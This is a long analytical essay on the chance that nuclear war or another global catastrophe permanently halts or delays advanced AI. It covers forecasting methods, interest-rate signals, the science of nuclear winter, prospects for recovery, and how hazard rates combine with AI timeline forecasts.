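In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict what other skilled forecasters will say, and the closest predictions earn the highest scores, so forecasts can be scored without the event happening. The 2022 tournament used this method for its long-run questions. If all the forecasters are trying to be accurate and can't coordinate, the best way to predict the others' answers may be to look for the answer the evidence supports.

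Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested reciprocal scoring by randomly assigning forecasters to different scoring methods. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. This is good evidence that the method makes people think carefully. But the researchers had to use questions whose answers they could check, so the test can't show that the method also works for nuclear extinction.

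The main danger of reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, is shared error. A forecaster who has good evidence for 5% but expects everyone else to say 1% will score higher by saying 1%. If everyone reasons this way, the group can agree on 1% even though most members believe the risk is higher. Karger and colleagues, who recommended the method for existential risks in 2022, accepted that the gains in knowledge might be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

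*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) turns a similar idea into a market. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. When it closes, it pays all but the last few participants according to how closely their forecasts match the final one. The final forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and may have information of their own, so their forecast stands in for the outcome. This removes the payout problem because participants are paid while they are still alive.

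The substitute works only if forecasters keep bringing new information. If a hundred forecasters have all read the same studies of nuclear winter, the last may know no more than the tenth. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market that settles through the evidence participants submit, so that a price comes with reasons. This would help show whether forecasters had found anything new, but when the people who judge the evidence are also trading, the usual guarantees of honest judgement don't fully apply.

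### Interest rates as an indirect signal

Andrews and Farboodi give a general reason why ordinary bets can't measure extinction risk. An asset's price is its average payoff, weighted by how much investors value money in each possible future. That weight is zero after extinction, so the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same day depends only on futures where somebody survives. A Yes share and a guaranteed dollar are two such assets, so dividing one price by the other cancels out the chance of extinction from the result.

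Extinction risk can still affect interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they might not live to spend the money. If humanity has a 1% chance of dying out each year, a lender who would otherwise accept 2% above inflation needs about 3% (1.02/0.99 − 1). Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk thus adds roughly one percentage point to real interest rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this argument to infer what investors believed about AI. They start from the Ramsey rule, a standard equation in economics:

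r = ρ + σg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including for the risk of death), *g* is economic growth, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady spending to spending that rises over time. AI that kills everyone would raise ρ, and AI that makes everyone rich would raise *g*. Either would give people less reason to save, and so raise *r*. At the end of 2022, 30-year US government bonds paid only 1.6% above inflation, so Chow and colleagues concluded that investors didn't expect either outcome soon.

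The rate has since risen a lot. Halperin gives 2.75% for late March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). A 30-year TIPS auction in August reached 2.973% (TipsWatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). By early December even ten-year bonds yielded 2.95% (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

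If fear of extinction caused the whole 30-year rise of about 1.4 points, the rise would imply a 1.4% risk each year, or about 25% over twenty years. But the rise has more ordinary explanations. TipsWatch attributes most of the 2026 increase to an inflation shock, and Halperin points out that technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres.

Interest rates also can't show whether investors expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In the model that Chow and colleagues used, changing the chance of that from 0% to 100% raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The date when advanced AI is expected to arrive affects the rate far more.

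Some economists doubt the growth half of the argument. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if growth brings new goods that people badly want, they may keep saving for them. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) finds that interest rates could rise for a different reason, because people race to own wealth before AI replaces human labour. Blockworks reports that in a second model by Maresca, the safe interest rate is near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

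The data are just as hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term bond yields fell around the release dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. To produce that fall in a simple model, each release would have to cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. They consider these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save most of them.

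The risk of nuclear war could raise or lower interest rates. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of a war that halves everyone's spending but leaves bonds intact. In a standard model, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who has half as much to spend, so people save more, and a 2% interest rate falls to about 1%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would instead raise it to 3%. If investors thought the two were equally likely, the effects would roughly cancel.

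Cold War evidence is mixed on whether people who fear catastrophe save less. *AGI and the EMH* cites studies in which people who feared nuclear war did save less. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that Americans who feared it more saved more, while a comparison of 19 countries suggested that greater fear went with less saving.

The effect would also be far too small to detect. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.074% chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 works out to about 0.001% a year, which would add about 0.001 percentage points to interest rates. The average movements around AI releases were a hundred times larger.

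Share prices are also a poor measure of extinction risk. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models an AI-driven "singularity" that has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. In the model, raising the chance that it causes extinction from zero to 20% lowers the price of AI shares only from 10.4 to 10.2 times their yearly dividends. During the Cuban missile crisis, shares in companies based in cities more exposed to the missiles fell more than others, and one study concluded that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war. But an investor who expected to die in a full-scale war had no reason to sell shares because of it, so calm markets are weak evidence against Kennedy's estimate of one in three.

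### Which events a market can price

The use of a nuclear weapon is the best event for a market to price instead, because one or a few detonations would leave most traders and exchanges unharmed. The contract would have to exclude tests and pay interest. Even then, a 1% chance that the exchange fails or settles the contract wrongly would probably be larger than the risk of nuclear use in a calm year. The price is most useful over weeks or months in a crisis, when the risk may be several per cent, as traders believed it was in autumn 2022.

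A market could price the risk of a war killing ten million people over similar periods, provided that the war was far from most traders and somebody could count the dead. For the death of a tenth of humanity, *s* might be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, so the true odds would be two to five times those implied by the price, even if nothing else distorted it. For collapse and permanent halt, no contract that pays after the event gives a usable price at any horizon. The alternatives measure opinion, access to credit or the value of survival instead.

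## Whether a nuclear war would stop AI from being built

A nuclear war could delay advanced AI by a few years or by centuries, or prevent it forever. These outcomes would require very different amounts of destruction.

| Outcome | What the war has to destroy | When AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Chip factories, data centres or their power supply | Years or decades late |
| Long interruption | Industrial civilisation across most of the world, with most of the people who know how to run it | Centuries late, or more |
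| Permanent halt | Humanity, or its ability ever to rebuild industry | Never |

Written knowledge is the hardest of these things to destroy, because nearly every country has copies of the important textbooks and research papers. Skills are more fragile because much of what chip engineers know isn't written down, so survivors who found an intact factory and its manuals might be unable to run it.

### A war over Taiwan

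A war could delay AI even if no nuclear weapons were used. In the 2024 survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chip manufacturing capacity at 92%, with the rest in South Korea. That share has probably fallen, because TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona too and Intel has new production lines there, but most of the leading factories are still in Taiwan.

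The same 2021 report estimated that replacing Taiwan's factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. Three years looks optimistic, because TSMC's first Arizona plant took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, in peacetime and with experienced engineers from Taiwan. New factories would also need machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make.

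Existing chips would keep working, though, and researchers would keep finding ways to use them better. If advanced AI were otherwise five years away, and a war slowed progress to a third of its normal speed for four years, those four years would bring about 1.3 years' worth of progress. AI would then arrive about 2.7 years late. If replacing the factories took eight years, and progress stayed that slow throughout, AI would arrive about 5.3 years late. The delay could also be shorter, because governments at war sometimes spend heavily on new technology.

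A nuclear war between great powers would do much more damage to the chip industry. Nearly all advanced chips are made in the northern hemisphere, where the fighting would probably be, and a factory in one country depends on machines, chemicals and memory chips from several others. Rebuilding could take decades. The war would still delay AI rather than prevent it as long as some industrial countries survived, which depends largely on whether they could feed themselves.

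### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear winter would develop in five steps:

1. Fires. The heat of the explosions ignites cities, and the blast breaks buildings apart and starts more fires. If enough fires merge, they become a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and burns almost everything inside it.
2. Soot. Hot air carries soot upwards. Rain soon removes whatever stays in the lower atmosphere. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, because sunlight warms it and lifts it higher.
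3. Cooling. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. Land cools within weeks, and rainfall declines.
4. Crop loss. Growing seasons become too short or too cold, especially in Russia, China, North America and northern Europe.
5. Famine. Countries use up their stored food and stop exporting, and people in most of the world begin to starve.

Xia and colleagues (2022) linked models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would die. Their best-known estimates, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, are more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. The table gives four of the study's scenarios, in which all the weapons hit urban targets. The last column shows the number of people without food at the end of the second year.

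| War | Weapons | Soot, in millions of tonnes | Direct deaths | Without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US and allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

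The model uses the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion, so the smallest war would kill less than a tenth of humanity, but the next smallest would kill at least that many. In the largest war, farmland cools by almost 15 °C at the worst point, and crops yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years after it. About a billion people are still alive at the end of the second year, though more would presumably die later.

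The death tolls depend on politics as well as the climate. Xia and colleagues estimated that a war producing 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people, assuming that all international food trade stopped and farmers did not switch to hardier crops. If people instead shared food equally around the world, ate the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing, there would in principle be enough for everyone after the same war. Both perfect sharing and a complete end to trade for years are very unlikely. The model also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

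### The dispute about soot

Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the smallest of these wars in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, close to the 5 million that other researchers had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather removes it quickly, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

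They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere and found cooling similar to that in earlier studies. The two sides therefore largely agree about the effects of soot once it is high enough. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes their disagreement to how each side treats the fires and the soot they produce.

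The Los Alamos simulations left out moisture. When water vapour in a rising plume condenses, it releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. Without that heat, air about a kilometre above a burning city in the tropics would have to be at least 60 °C warmer than its surroundings to reach the stratosphere. In simulations, dry plumes were less than half as warm as they needed to be, while moist plumes reached the stratosphere. This is a serious problem for the Los Alamos result, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The soot would rise that high only if a firestorm formed, and a modern city of concrete and steel might not burn like Hiroshima. Rain inside the plume could also remove much of the soot on the way up.

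People on each side also suspect the other's motives. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects and those at the weapons laboratories mostly mild ones, and argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament worried instead that much of the research on nuclear winter comes from people who campaign for arms control. Both suspicions are reasonable, but they can't settle how high soot would rise.

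The US Congress requested the National Academies' independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee concluded that scientists can simulate the climate relatively well but understand much less about how the weapons would be used, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Uncertainty accumulates at each step, so nobody can yet predict precisely what a given war would do. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate cooling or deaths.

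The committee also proposed more realistic war scenarios for future studies. The largest involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia and colleagues' largest scenario, aimed at a mix of urban and other targets. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads and half of them hit cities, this war would produce about 34 million tonnes of soot. In Xia and colleagues' model, 37 million tonnes leaves about 2 billion people without food. The war could produce more soot than this estimate, because the densest cities produce the most and might be hit first, or far less if Reisner and colleagues are right.

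| Step | Evidence from real events | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Firestorms in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden | How a modern city burns after a nuclear explosion |
| Soot | Smoke from huge forest fires in Canada and Australia reached the stratosphere | Whether hundreds of times as much soot would do the same |
| Cooling | Volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet | Millions of tonnes of soot that stay up for years |
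| Crop loss | Harvests failed after the eruption of Tambora in 1815 | A sudden cooling several times larger |
| Famine | Past famines and export bans | Food shortages in most countries at once |

Researchers at the University of Exeter used a British climate model to simulate a small nuclear war at the Ukraine-Russia border. In the simulation, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year and Russia by about 5 °C, according to the university's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. A panel of 21 scientists will report to the United Nations in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. But more climate models and another review cannot replace better evidence about burning cities.

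### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.074%, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, Vasco Grilo, who has worked as a contractor for a group that studies how to feed people after disasters, estimates the chance at about 6 in a trillion a year. The superforecasters' estimate is 1.6 million times his, and the nuclear experts' is about 12 million times his.

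Grilo multiplies three numbers. The chance of a nuclear attack is 1.31% a year, taken from a Metaculus forecast. If an attack happens, there is a 4.22% chance that the world can no longer produce enough food for everyone, even if people share it well. If that happens, there is a one in a million chance of extinction:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 = 5.5 in 10 billion a year

Grilo then takes the geometric mean of this result and a much lower estimate, 6.4 in 100 trillion, based on the sizes of past wars. The table compares these steps with the superforecasters' median forecasts, converted to yearly rates.

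| Step | Superforecasters | Grilo |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack in a given year | 0.5% (killing over 1,000 people) | 1.3% |
| Global disaster in a given year | 0.05% (a tenth of humanity dies) | 0.06% (too little food for everyone) |
| Extinction, given that disaster | 1 in 54 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Extinction in a given year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| After averaging with past wars | | 1 in 170 billion |

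Grilo thinks a nuclear attack is more likely than the superforecasters do, and their estimates of the chance of a global disaster are almost equal, although they define it differently. Nearly all of the gap between their extinction estimates comes from the last two steps. Grilo's estimate of the chance that a disaster leads to extinction is about 18,500 times lower, and averaging with past wars lowers Grilo's overall estimate by another factor of 93.

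Even the dispute over soot matters little to this gap. Grilo's calculation allows for both sides' estimates of how much soot each kiloton sends into the stratosphere, which differ by a factor of almost 70. It gives a low chance of global food shortage mainly because most nuclear wars would probably be much smaller than the worst case. Metaculus users gave only an 11% chance of more than 1,000 detonations if there was at least one deadly attack, and expected about a third of detonations to be aimed at cities.

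A disaster would probably rarely cause human extinction, because every country and every isolated community would have to fail for everyone to die. In Xia and colleagues' worst scenario, the world could still grow enough food to keep more than half of its people alive, if they used it as efficiently as possible. Australia and New Zealand would do better than most countries, because their climate would stay warm enough to grow wheat. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* works out how New Zealand could feed itself without foreign trade. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* designs balanced diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, using foods that people could produce with little sunlight.

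However, one in a million is a very confident estimate for something that has never happened. If there is a 1% chance that Grilo has misunderstood the problem and that the true chance of extinction after such a food shortage is 1 in 1,000, that possibility alone adds about 1 in 180 million to the annual risk of extinction, roughly 900 times Grilo's final figure. Grilo anticipates this objection and replies that a tiny probability is not always a sign of a bad model, because extinction is far more extreme than, say, a recession. That is true, but the wars in Grilo's historical data could not have caused a nuclear winter, so they are weak evidence about one.

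The superforecasters' 1 in 54 seems too high, since a war that kills a tenth of humanity leaves more than 7 billion people alive. A figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 seems more reasonable, though this is a guess. The chance of nuclear extinction would then be between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 200 million a year.

### Whether civilisation would collapse

A collapse without recovery would also halt AI permanently, but Grilo considers a global collapse very unlikely, partly because nuclear weapons can directly destroy only a limited area. Russia could launch the largest first strike of any country, which could destroy about 65,000 square kilometres, an area smaller than Portugal and equal to 3.4% of the world's urban area.

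This comparison understates the danger, because a small part of the urban area contains most of the refineries, ports, government offices and power stations that everyone else depends on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited exchange could make food prices soar and water and power systems fail far from any explosion. The National Academies committee thought that global connections could spread the damage but also help countries recover. A country would suffer from losing its imports, but it may have undamaged trading partners that could help it rebuild.

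Ozone loss would be another problem for survivors. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, cite simulations in which ultraviolet light in the tropics exceeds three times the level considered extreme six to ten years after a war between the United States and Russia. They found that the effect on skin cancer would be small compared with the harm from famine. After a war that large, skin cancer deaths would fall slightly, because soot would block sunlight in the early years. The effect on crops could matter more, but nobody has measured it.

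### Recovery after a collapse

If civilisation did collapse, the survivors would have a much better start than the first farmers. Luisa Rodriguez studied what would happen if half, 90% or even 99.99% of humanity died, and concluded in 2020 that none of these losses would be likely to lead directly to extinction. Stored food, tools and fuel would give survivors time to learn how to support themselves, and some communities already know how.

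Toby Ord notes in *The Precipice* (2020) that farming and cities developed independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people tend to develop them when conditions allow. Survivors would also have domesticated crops, books and large amounts of refined metal. William MacAskill adds in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that societies often recover quickly from terrible destruction. Hiroshima's population, for example, returned to its pre-bombing level in little more than a decade.

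Comparisons with past populations support them. Even if a war killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, many times more than when farming began. In Xia and colleagues' worst scenario, about a billion people would survive, roughly the world's population in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution was under way.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who studies global catastrophes, and others are more doubtful that civilisation would recover. Hiroshima rebuilt with help from the rest of Japan, but no such help would be available after a global collapse. Farming began several times, but the Industrial Revolution began only once, so there is much less evidence that people would repeat it.

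Survivors of a nuclear war might not industrialise again, partly because they could lack fuel. Britain industrialised with coal that was close to the surface, and people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. MacAskill shares this worry and argues for leaving some coal in the ground as insurance. But large deposits near the surface remain, and survivors could also use charcoal, wind and water power. Relying on these sources might make a second industrial revolution slower and more expensive, but probably not impossible. Metals are a smaller problem, because ruined cities would contain more usable steel and copper than most mines.

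Losing skills would probably delay recovery more than losing materials. A village with a library could relearn crop rotation within a few years and perhaps build a simple generator within a generation. But advanced chips require extremely pure materials and thousands of specialised suppliers, which only a large, rich economy can support. Many records would disappear, because hard drives fail within decades and few survivors would have the electricity to copy them. It originally took more than two centuries to get from steam engines to today's chips.

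Repeated wars could interrupt the recovery again and again. Survivors might fight over food and land, and some nuclear weapons could remain. This would matter more for the length of the interruption than for whether it ever ended. Suppose each attempt at recovery has a 50% chance of reaching advanced AI, a 45% chance of another collapse and a 5% chance of permanent failure. After another collapse, survivors try again with the same odds. The chance that some attempt eventually succeeds is

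0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.05) = 91%

These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that the final probability depends only on how likely success is compared with permanent failure, so a collapse that allows another attempt doesn't change it. The main doubt is that the odds might worsen with each attempt, as people use up more fuel and lose more knowledge.

Ord also gave a low estimate, a 0.1% chance that nuclear war would cause extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential by 2120. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, so if both estimates are right, about one catastrophe in forty would lead to one of these outcomes. Some of those futures might still contain AI, because a surviving civilisation could lose its potential in ways other than failing to build it.

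### Would a recovered civilisation build AI?

A civilisation that had recovered its industry would have most of the reasons people have now to build AI. AI would be useful for medicine, business and war. Old records might also show that someone had once come close to building it, and people are more willing to spend money on something they know is possible.

The new civilisation might also decide not to build AI, especially if it blamed advanced technology for the collapse. Grilo quotes MacAskill's view that the biggest long-term effect of a nuclear war could be its influence on the values of the civilisation that returns. But to prevent AI permanently, a ban would have to hold in every country capable of building it for as long as the civilisation lasted. If there were only a 0.1% chance each year that somebody built it, the chance over 3,000 years would be 95%.

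Most collapses would therefore delay AI by centuries rather than prevent it. The difference hardly matters to people alive today, who would not live to see AI either way, but it greatly affects the probability that nobody ever builds it. Even among nuclear wars that kill a tenth of humanity, probably no more than a few in a hundred would permanently stop AI from being built.

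## Calculating the chance that catastrophe comes before AI

If advanced AI were certain to arrive in exactly 20 years, and the chance of a catastrophe each year were h, the chance of a catastrophe first would be 1 − (1 − h)^20. But AI could arrive within a year or take several decades, so the calculation has to average over many possible dates.

### Two rates in competition

The simplest way to do this is to treat the arrival of AI like a catastrophe and give it a constant yearly rate, *a*. The average wait is then 1/*a* years, so a rate of 5% a year means an average wait of 20 years. The chance that neither event has happened after *t* years is e^(−(h + a)t), and the chance that a catastrophe then strikes in the next short interval d*t* is *h* d*t*. Adding this up over all future times, from zero to infinity, gives

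∫ h e^(−(h + a)t) dt = h / (h + a)

The result is easier to see with 1,000 imaginary worlds in which neither event has happened yet. If *h* is 0.24% and *a* is 5%, about 2.4 of these worlds have a catastrophe in the coming year and 50 get advanced AI. Catastrophe comes first in 2.4 of the 52.4 worlds where either event happens, or 4.6%. This proportion is the same in every later year, so the overall chance that catastrophe comes first is also 4.6%.

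The table applies the formula to four yearly rates estimated earlier.

| Annual rate | Event | Average wait of 5 years | Average wait of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Nuclear weapons kill ten million people (superforecasters, 2024) | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | A tenth of humanity dies from any cause except AI (2022 tournament) | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.24% | Nuclear weapons kill ten million people (experts, 2024) | 1.2% | 4.6% |
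| 1.2% | Any nuclear use (Laplace's rule, record since 1945) | 5.7% | 19% |

The 19% is the chance of any nuclear use at all, not a more pessimistic answer to the same question as the 4.6%.

A constant *a* is unrealistic, because it means that progress never brings AI any closer, but the assumption has little effect on the result when *h* is small. The chance that a catastrophe comes first is then roughly *h* times the average wait for AI, however the possible dates are spread out. If *h* is 0.24% a year, the chance is 4.6% with a constant *a* and an average wait of 20 years, and 4.7% if AI arrives in exactly 20 years.

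The calculation has to use the average wait for AI, but forecasters usually report the median. Suppose someone gives AI a 90% chance of arriving in five years and a 10% chance of taking a hundred. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.24% a year, using the median wait of five years gives a 1.2% chance that catastrophe comes first. The correct figure is 3.2%, and two thirds of it comes from the 10% chance of a hundred-year wait.

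### From a catastrophe to a permanent halt

The chance that a catastrophe prevents AI forever equals these figures multiplied by the share of catastrophes that cause a permanent halt. For nuclear wars that kill a tenth of humanity, that share is probably no more than a few percent. The calculations below use 3% and assume it also applies to pandemics and other causes.

The 3% applies only to events that kill a tenth of humanity, so the other rates have to be converted to that threshold before they are multiplied by 3%. The superforecasters' answers in 2022 suggest that about one nuclear attack in eight would become that deadly. The experts' medians from 2022 and 2024 suggest that about half of wars that kill ten million people would.

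| Starting point | Annual rate for a tenth of humanity | Before AI, with an average wait of 20 years | Permanent halt before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause except AI, 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.06% |
| Ten million nuclear deaths, 0.24% | 0.12% | 2.3% | 0.07% |
| Any nuclear use, 1.2% | 0.15% | 2.9% | 0.09% |

With an average wait of five years, the figures in the last column fall to about 0.02%.

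Multiplying the 19% chance of nuclear use by 3% without the conversion gives 0.6%, which is more than six times too high. A similar mistake can make the estimate too low. In 2022 the superforecasters thought nuclear extinction by 2030 was 4,000 times less likely than a nuclear attack killing over 1,000 people, but only 500 times less likely than one killing a tenth of humanity. Multiplying the chance of the larger attack by 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 500 would make the estimated risk of extinction eight times too low.

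Converting the yearly rate is also better than converting the final probability. Multiplying the final 19% by one in eight gives 2.4%, while converting the yearly rate gives 2.9%. The first figure is too low because it ignores everything after the first nuclear attack. If that attack were small, a much larger war could still follow before AI arrives.

The three rows agree well, but they aren't independent. Two depend on the 2022 superforecasters, and all use the same 3%, which is a guess. The table omits the superforecasters' 0.05% for ten million deaths, which can't be converted because two years earlier they had given a slightly higher rate for 800 million.

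### When forecasters expect advanced AI

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive changed a lot in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

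The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research, like this kind of mathematics, rewards persistence and a talent for connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. AI research may suit these systems even better, because a laboratory mainly wants a method that works and doesn't need a deep theory of why.

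In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

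In late November, Patel hosted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion producing AI more capable than any human expert was more than 50% likely before 2029. Erdil put the chance at 10% to 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. If each improvement makes the next one easier for long enough, a decade of progress could happen in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence in that.

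Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected a longer wait. Most expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, with a median date of 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, says the survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms top-decile experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

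The table takes each date to mean the middle of that year and treats it as a median, though reading Patel's date as a median is an interpretation. With a constant arrival rate, the average wait is the median wait divided by 0.69.

| Forecast | Average wait | Ten million nuclear deaths first, at 0.24% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: 35% to 65% before 2028 | 1 to 2.5 years | 0.2% to 0.6% |
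| Patel: by 2030 | 5 years | 1.2% |
| Erdil: 2040 | 20 years | 4.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel: 2050 | 34 years | 7.5% |

The highest result is about thirty times the lowest, even though every row uses the same nuclear risk. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of that risk differed by a factor of only five.

Some of the gap comes from definitions. Full automation presumably includes physical work, so Erdil may expect AI that can do nearly all intellectual work well before 2040. The panel's date understates the wait because it covers only futures where AGI arrives before 2100. This leaves out the longest waits, which carry the most risk of catastrophe.

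There are good reasons to give the later dates less weight. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the evidence that changed Patel's mind. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. But this record covers a short period, and someone can be right about the next 18 months and wrong about how hard the last steps to advanced AI will be.

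Even a small weight on the later dates matters. Someone who finds Patel and Erdil equally credible would average the two results and get 2.9%. About four fifths of that comes from the possibility that Erdil is right.

### Whether the forecast already includes a catastrophe

The formula uses the rate at which AI would arrive if no catastrophe happened. Some surveys ask for forecasts under that assumption. The group AI Impacts, for example, has told the AI researchers it surveys to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. The researchers' forecasts therefore leave out the risk of nuclear war, so anyone who wants the actual chance of AI by a given year has to account for the risk of catastrophe separately.

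Other AI forecasts already include the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they would agree if they did. Panel members who expected a war to delay AI by twenty years could give a later year, and those who feared a collapse could give a lower probability.

Lowering a forecast that already includes the risk of catastrophe counts that risk twice. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2043 if nothing goes wrong, sees a 30% chance that a war delays it past that date, and therefore answers 35%. A reader who reduces the 35% by 30% to account for war gets 24.5%.

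Forecasts can also exclude some disruptions but not others. Lifland and colleagues predict that AI systems better at research than any human will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, but only if nobody slows down. Neither condition covers war, though the risk of war over such short periods would hardly change the numbers.

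### A paper with a 40% chance of derailment

The most detailed published attempt to include the risk of catastrophe in an AI forecast is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote for a contest in 2023. They count AI as "transformative" only if it can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies are using it on a large scale. They multiply the probabilities of ten steps and get a 0.4% chance of such AI by 2043. Three of the steps are avoiding derailment by war, by pandemics and by a severe economic depression.

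| Cause of derailment | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| War | 30% | 10% |
| Pandemics | 10% | 5% |
| Severe depression | 5% | 2% |
| At least one of them | 40% | 16% |

"Derailed" means delayed past the deadline, even if AI is developed later. That is why the figures are lower for 2100 than for 2043, although a longer period leaves more time for wars. If a war in 2035 sets AI back fifteen years, it arrives too late for the 2043 deadline but well before 2100.

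Most of the 30% for war doesn't involve nuclear weapons either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, most likely caused by an invasion of Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war delays AI beyond that year. They give a 10% chance of a nuclear war between great powers and a 70% chance that it causes a long enough delay, which makes 7%. A 10% chance over twenty years is about 0.5% a year, which is between the experts' rate for ten million deaths and Laplace's rate for any nuclear use.

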